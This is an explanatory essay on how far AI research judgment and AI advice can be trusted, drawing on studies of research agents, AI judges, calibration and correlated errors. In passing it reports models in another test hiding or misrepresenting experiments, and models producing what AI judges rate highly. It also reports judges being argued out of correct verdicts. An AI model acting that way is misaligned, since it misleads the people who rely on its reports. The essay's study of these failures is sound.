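In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper answering it. The submitted papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote them, having spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

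One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for experiments.

| Authors' rating of the agent's paper | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
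| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the authors' early approaches.

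Their judgment failed when those ideas met difficulties. The agent working on changed data tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small tests and artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could work, and spent most of the remaining time defending that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

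A calculation shows how little a weak experiment can rule out. Suppose each of six ideas has a one in three chance of working. A small experiment detects a working idea only 30 percent of the time, and makes a useless one look good 5 percent of the time. After a failed experiment, the chance that the idea works is:

(1/3 × 0.7) / (1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.95) = 0.27

The failed experiment lowers the chance that the idea works only from 33 to 27 percent. If the ideas are independent and all six experiments fail, there is still an 85 percent chance that at least one of the ideas works. A researcher who understood this would run a larger experiment on the best idea before giving up on it.

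The personas agent stopped exploring too early for a different reason. It had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it saw encouraging results from the first and ignored the other two. The original paper's authors thought the agent's choice of personality traits and data was poorly justified.

Both agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which was given only the paper and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and gave too much weight to another, more lenient reviewing tool. They could have started again using a fresh copy of the model with no record of the failed approach, but they rarely did. Both finished with more than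 half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left for developing the best one. It did find a real dataset, but its paper had most of the same weaknesses.

Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not hide or misrepresent experiments to make their results look better. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The tasks may explain the difference, since Epoch AI's models had to raise a number and these agents did not, but the two studies also used mostly different models.

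### How much the rejections show

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. No people attempted the questions under the same limits, and the original authors had spent far longer on them.

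Experts on the question gave the agents' work ratings of 1 and 2 out of 6, which are much worse than a narrow miss, and the agents' records show specific mistakes that do not depend on the reviewers' taste. Rejection by a conference would not mean much by itself, because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

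Other AI systems have had papers accepted. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. The company Intology reported that a major language research conference accepted its system's paper, which was prepared with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

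Kirgis and colleagues also did not test the strongest agents available. They left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have contributed to its poor result in Epoch AI's test.

### Can AI tell good ideas from bad ones?

The AI reviewer's rejections don't show that models can recognise weak research even when they can't improve it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A fair test has to include good ideas too.

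Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas from published papers had performed better in experiments (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025). They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on thousands of earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. On language research, it was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for human experts. Without this training, leading models of the time did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that AI can learn to judge some research ideas from past results, as a statistical formula can. But every pair came with a stated question and a measured outcome, and someone had already thought both ideas worth testing.

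Ratings of a research idea can mislead when they are given before anyone tries it, because the idea can have flaws that appear only in practice. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an expert or a language model. When other researchers reviewed the finished projects, ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly further than ratings of the experts' ideas.

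Newer models are better at finding ideas. According to a page of notes titled *METR*, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. But Mythos Preview still judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues found much the same faults.

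METR has also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is rapid progress on an open-ended task, but apparently a design can come close to METR's standard and still not be one its staff would use.

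Research judgment also seems to vary between models on more structured tasks. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents repeatedly try to improve a measured result. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method, but open-ended research also requires choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results.

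### Is AI already speeding up research?

The evidence suggests that AI is useful to the companies that build it, even if its research judgment is weak. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

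Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it said the figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

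AI could produce a large gain of this kind without any research judgment. Suppose coding takes 60 of every 100 hours that researchers work, and AI makes it eight times as fast. Coding then takes 7.5 hours and everything else still takes 40, so researchers finish the same work in 47.5 hours, or about 2.1 times as fast. The result would be about the same if AI instead made every part of the work, including choosing a direction, about twice as fast, so you can't tell from the overall speed-up which of these happened.

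Faster experiments can also make up for poor judgment. A team that can test 20 ideas in the time it once took to test five has less need to know in advance which is best. This works when each test takes little time and money and has a clear result, but it helps less when a test takes years or nobody agrees what would count as success.

METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence than company statistics that the model caused the speedup. But the researchers chose the goal and people worked alongside the model, so the result does not show how well Fable 5 would choose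 a goal itself.

Anthropic has made a more direct claim about judgment. According to The Decoder, it said people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research. Even if that is right, the percentage does not show how much each decision matters. The few that people still make might include which problem to study and when to abandon it.

Tests on real work suggest that people still have much to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time inside AI companies with estimates based on benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times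 too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times for Google's. These ratios do not measure the effect of task structure alone, because the internal tasks may also differ from the benchmarks in difficulty and marking. They do suggest that a company can get a great deal of help from models that often fail when working alone.

### Philosophy and other work with no decisive check

Proofs and experiments can't settle some research questions. Philosophers argue about what makes an action right, and AI safety researchers argue about what it would mean for a system to share human values, so a bad argument in these fields can survive for a long time.

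METR's recent tests included scoring philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people. But because the score is based on agreement with experts, a model could lose marks for noticing something they missed.

One way around this is to test AI on the parts of a philosophical problem that experts agree on. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) does this. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would leave the open one, and nothing otherwise. Philosophers disagree about what to do but agree about what each major theory recommends. Evidential decision theory, for example, says to take only the closed box, because people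 who do so nearly always find the million.

The researchers therefore asked models some questions with uncontroversial answers and others on which experts disagree. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones. This might mean that better reasoning leads to that theory, or only that the more capable models learned from text that favoured it. The test can show that a model understands the dispute, but not whether its opinion is right.

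In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, so it is important that they reason about philosophy in a human-like way. He does not think this means building systems that people would trust to rule the universe. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), he argued that experimental safety research is easier to evaluate than conceptual work, and that automating experimental research first could help people find better ways to check the conceptual work.

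Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, because training on human ratings leaves the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Experiments on easier questions would help only if the methods that worked on them also caught those mistakes. One could test this by asking a model to review arguments in which an expert had hidden a serious flaw, along with sound arguments to detect a model that objects to everything. But the test would contain only flaws that experts already knew how to recognise.

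People rely on human philosophers partly because they have different teachers and temperaments, so one often notices what another has missed. Copies of the same AI model could all make the same mistake, even if they gave different arguments for it, so agreement among a thousand copies would be no more reassuring than one copy's answer. This difference weakens the argument that people can delegate to AI because they already rely on philosophers, who get no decisive feedback either.

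## What would justify trusting AI judgment in a high-stakes domain?

Hospitals, companies and governments have to decide how far to rely on AI long before anyone settles such arguments. They can start by asking four questions about the particular decision they want help with:

1. Are there stable cues that a judge could learn to use?
2. Do results come back soon, and for the options people rejected as well as the ones they chose?
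3. How rare is the costly error?
4. How closely does the test match the way people will use the system?

The table gives rough answers for six decisions.

| Decision | Stable cues | Results | Costly error | Match between test and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Many, such as signals and the movement of other cars | Immediate, and crashes are easy to recognise | Rare, but cars cover enough miles to count crashes | Close, except in unusual scenes such as road closures |
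| Acute diagnosis | Many, though patients may not mention them | Often within days, but doctors may never hear them | Rare on an advice line | Fair with real patients, poor with written cases |
| Hiring | Weak | After months, and only for people hired | Common | Fair |
| Long-range policy | Few or none | After decades, and only for the policy chosen | Unknown | Poor |
| Military crisis advice | Some in combat, few for predicting a rival's leaders | Only for the choice made, and from few crises | Very rare, and perhaps irreversible | Poor, because players know an exercise is not real |
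| Releasing a new AI model | Uncertain, because each model differs from the last | Some harms within weeks, others perhaps never noticed | Rare, and the worst may have no precedent | Partial, because models may suspect a test |

An AI system can be useful even when the cues are weak. An employer makes many hiring decisions and can count the failures, so it can find out whether the system does slightly better than its managers. A government that gets AI advice during a military crisis may never have enough cases to find out, even if the advice is good.

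The answers also differ between tasks within one profession. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. They also describe how the USS Vincennes, a US Navy ship, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988. Crews can practise telling airliners from warplanes thousands of times and learn at once whether they were right, but nobody can practise predicting how Iran's government will respond to such a mistake. An AI system could earn a navy's trust on the first task but not the second, so it makes more sense to decide whether to trust AI with each task than with a whole job.

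### Five conditions for relying on an algorithm

Kahneman and Klein give loan approval as a case where algorithms should replace people. Defaults are hard to predict because few borrowers default, and lenders that switched to algorithms got fairer, faster and cheaper decisions. Kahneman and Klein set five conditions for building and using an algorithm. Current AI systems meet some of these conditions more easily than a simple formula does, and others less easily.

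1. **People are confident that the list of variables is adequate.** A language model has no fixed list. It can use anything in the conversation, including an unusual fact that a formula has no place for. But the important facts still have to reach it, and models have often failed to ask for them.
2. **There is a reliable, measurable criterion.** AI does not supply one. A taxi company can count crashes, but a government has nothing comparable for a 30-year energy policy.
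3. **There is a body of similar cases.** Models have read about an enormous number of cases, but often not how they turned out. An advice line with years of calls and hospital records is much better placed than a government facing its third crisis in a decade.
4. **The benefits justify the cost.** This condition has become easier to meet, because a general model can attempt a new task without anyone building a formula for it. Testing the model on that task still costs money, and an organisation that got the system cheaply may be tempted to skip it.
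5. **Changing conditions are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete.** AI systems often do worse than formulas here, because developers keep replacing them. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one software test, because it left out key facts more often. A company that had tested the older model would need to test again.

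Kahneman and Klein add that people must keep supervising an algorithm but become passive and less vigilant when one is in charge. This tendency, called automation bias, weakens the common assurance that a person will check the AI's work. If a system makes one mistake in 200 recommendations and a nurse reviews 40 a day, she will encounter about one mistake a week. After months of approving mostly correct advice, she may miss one. The hospital can measure this by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong and seeing whether she catches it.

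### Evidence when outcomes are late or contested

The easiest evidence to gather comes from testing the system on past cases without showing it the outcomes. A medical advice line could give an AI system transcripts of old calls and compare its answers with hospital records. This would show whether the system recognises a heart attack from the facts in a transcript, but not whether it would have asked about jaw pain, because the human adviser had already chosen the questions.

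Past cases are least useful for testing judgment in decisions like those in a military crisis. A model's training data includes many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, so the model cannot judge the crisis as if the ending were unknown. History also doesn't show what would have happened if President Kennedy had ordered an air strike, so testers have no outcome they can use to score a model that recommends one.

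In silent running, the system advises on live cases, but the people making the decisions never see its advice. Because the cases are live, the answers cannot have leaked, and because the advice is unseen, bad advice does no harm. This works well when the correct answer does not depend on the decision. For example, whether a caller is having a heart attack does not depend on what the adviser tells her. It works badly for hiring, because the firm never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Silent running also can't show whether people would follow good advice or notice bad advice.

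A randomised trial can show that by giving the AI's recommendations to some advisers but not others and comparing what happens to their callers. The main difficulty is that the trial may have to be very large. Suppose one caller in 1,000 is having a heart attack and advisers miss 20 percent of these cases, or 2 in every 10,000 calls. A trial would need about 235,000 calls in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 1 in 10,000, by the usual statistical standard. Researchers need far fewer calls if they measure something more common, such as how often advisers ask the right questions. That may be why the study in Nairobi clinics found fewer clinical errors but no clear difference in how patients fared.

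Organisations can also introduce a system in stages, starting with decisions where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and extending its use as its record grows. Waymo's record is now long enough to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers. But the first decisions an organisation hands over are usually the easiest, so success on them may not carry over to harder ones. A short record is also weak evidence about rare errors, since a system that fails 3 times in 1,000 on average could still make 1,000 decisions without a failure.

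AI companies also release models in stages. Google at first gave one of its models only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A limited release can reveal common faults before millions of people encounter them. It is less likely to reveal what a determined criminal could do with the model, because the selected users probably don't include any criminals.

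### Grading by experts

If a decision's outcome won't be known in time, someone has to grade the judgment itself. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI interviews experts about their reasoning, turns it into written standards, and builds AI judges that apply them. The company first tried this on AI systems' answers about the news. Experts agreed fairly well about which answers were neutral (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge scored 0.86 out of 1 for matching their consensus.

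This is a reasonable way to measure neutrality, because no later event could prove the experts wrong. It is less convincing for intelligence analysis. Goldfarb and colleagues list that field among those where experts may have the regularity and feedback they need, but Shanteau's review put intelligence analysts among the professionals who performed poorly, and an AI judge that matched such experts perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

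Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expertise breaks down in long-range political prediction, but they reply that experts do much better with structured methods and regular calibration, as the best forecasters have shown. Those forecasters, however, improved in tournaments that scored them against real events. Experts who write a grading standard and check it only against one another's grades get no such feedback. Expert agreement is therefore good evidence only if someone has shown separately that the experts are skilled at the task.

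### Can AI models act as judges?

AI judges are cheap enough to grade millions of answers, but their verdicts can be unstable. *Jagged Judges*, a Meta study published in August 2026, tested nine models from four companies. The models judged, for example, whether a request to a chatbot was safe or whether a person or an AI had written a passage. They then faced up to ten rounds of objections. Some were scripted, such as a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, and others came from another AI model trying to change the verdict.

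Repeating the question or making a trivial change to it altered only 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. According to the study's summary, scripted objections changed 25 to 71 percent of verdicts, and the AI persuaders changed 62 to 91 percent. Those two ranges appear to reflect variation across judging tasks, not models, and the persuaders' range probably counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. In the round-by-round results, the persuaders had changed about half of the verdicts by the tenth round.

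When judges changed their verdicts on tasks with a right answer, 56 to 63 percent of the changes after scripted objections were from right to wrong, as were 70 percent of those after an AI persuader's objections. A judge that got 80 out of 100 cases right and then changed 50 verdicts, 35 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, would end with 60 right. The judges could not tell good objections from bad ones well enough to benefit from the argument. They did not necessarily give up right answers more readily than wrong ones, because a judge that was right 80 percent of the time and changed its verdicts at random would make 80 percent of its changes for the worse.

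The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. When they checked ordinary cases from one dataset, scripted objections changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, though AI persuaders were about as successful as they had been on the borderline cases. The researchers did not test people under the same pressure, and companies have since released newer models. Most AI judges give one verdict and never receive an objection, but an AI adviser in a military crisis probably would, from a minister who disliked its first answer and kept asking.

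The study also found that verdicts were most likely to change in cases where the nine models had disagreed before anyone objected. An organisation could therefore ask several models and send any case they disagree on to a person.

Models may also learn to please AI judges. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI judge will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, high marks from an AI judge would overstate how well the model serves its users.

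### Does the recommendation survive a change in the question?

A user without an answer key can still check how far a recommendation holds. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes sorting recommendations into four categories. In one example, someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

| Category | What happens to the recommendation in tests |
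|---|---|
| No warrant | It changes when the user repeats or rewords the question |
| Conditional warrant | It survives rewording but changes in a more specific case, such as engineering students |
| Basic warrant | It also survives in specific cases but changes in a broader or related one, such as high-school students |
| Strong warrant | It survives all of these tests |

A model's advice can change for good reason. For example, it might recommend an antacid to a caller with an upset stomach, but an ambulance if the caller also has diabetes and an aching jaw. The advice depends on those additional facts, so the adviser can ask about them before recommending either.

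Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 everyday and professional questions. Recommendations in the stronger categories tended to be on questions where people agreed, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.59 across the seven models. In a separate test, experts assigned or checked the categories beforehand, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched them in 60 percent of cases.

Neither comparison shows that the recommendations lead to good results, because a model that recommended an antacid to every caller, whatever their symptoms, would pass every test.

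### Does a model know when it is guessing?

An AI system that could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong could pass them to a person. Its stated confidence does not reliably identify them. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100 percent confidence but changed their answers when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45 percent confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its answer did not change in any test.

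Artificial Analysis measures something similar with hard factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model fails to answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and questions the model declined to answer. In October 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November it was 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

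The chance that an answer is wrong depends on both this rate and how much the model knows. Readers can calculate that chance from the published scores for three of the models, leaving out partial answers.

| Model | Right, out of 100 questions | Wrong | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 21% |

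Of the three models, Opus 5.5 answers the most of these questions correctly, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. An adviser who can look up whatever the model cannot answer would be safer with Argon. Someone who can easily check each answer might prefer Opus.

Evidently, knowing more does not stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in both overall ability and factual accuracy, but guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. One cause is how people score tests. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question. On such a test, a model with a 20 percent chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by guessing. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model would lose an average of 0.6 points by guessing, and would score higher by admitting that it doesn't know.

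Developers can reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the questions, the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra. But a low rate is not enough on its own to justify trust, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. It is also easier for a model to admit that it does not know a fact than to notice that a caller has left one out.

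When the outcomes of a model's predictions become known, an organisation can check the model's calibration, as researchers do with weather forecasters. The outcomes of long-range policy arrive too late for this check, so a model's confidence is least useful where other evidence is also scarce.

### Is human judgment any better?

Much of this caution also applies to people. Most human advisers have never taken a test that closely matches their work, and many never learn how their advice turned out. Formulas have matched or beaten clinicians in most comparisons, and some AI systems have done better than doctors in consultations. If human advisers miss 20 of every 100 heart attacks and an AI system would miss 10, each year of delay for further testing means 10 more missed heart attacks in every 100. The fair test compares the system with the people it would replace or assist, on the same cases,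 rather than requiring it never to fail.

Poor human judgment is a strong argument for trusting AI in domains where someone has compared the two. The argument is weaker for military crises and long-range policy, because evidence that people judge badly doesn't show that AI judges better. If a domain has no stable cues, both will fail, and AI may only produce bad judgments faster and make them more persuasive.

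An AI system that gives better advice on average than human advisers can still carry a greater risk of disaster, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people with the same unusual symptoms each call a different human adviser, and each adviser independently has a 5 percent chance of giving dangerous advice. About 50 callers will get dangerous advice, and nearly always between 36 and 64. Suppose instead that all 1,000 consult the same model, and there is a 5 percent chance that it misunderstands these symptoms every time. The average is still 50, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 people get dangerous advice.

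Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Two independent advisers would both be wrong about one time in 400, but two copies of the model would both be wrong one time in 20. Real cases fall between these extremes, because human advisers learn from the same textbooks and a model may answer differently when a caller describes the symptoms differently. Once somebody finds a shared error, though, the developer can correct every copy at once. Using models from different companies may also help, but they learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

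Relying on AI could also deprive people of the practice that makes them skilled. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues warn of this loss and of a future in which people no longer check AI systems' work. They argue from principle and do not measure how much skill people lose. But research on expertise gives reason to take the warning seriously, since intuition becomes skilled only through long practice with feedback. An adviser who takes 5,000 calls a year gets roughly five that involve heart attacks. If AI takes 90 percent of the calls at random, she gets roughly one every two years. We could then hardly expect her to supervise the system, or to discover new cues as the neonatal nurses did.

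People can stay in practice without adding much risk for callers. Suppose the advice line sends 5 percent of its calls to advisers who work without AI, and they miss 20 percent of heart attacks while the AI misses 10 percent. In 200,000 calls, these advisers would handle about ten of the 200 heart attacks and miss about two, one more than the AI would have missed. The advice line could prevent most such extra misses by having the adviser decide first and then showing her the AI's answer before the caller hangs up.
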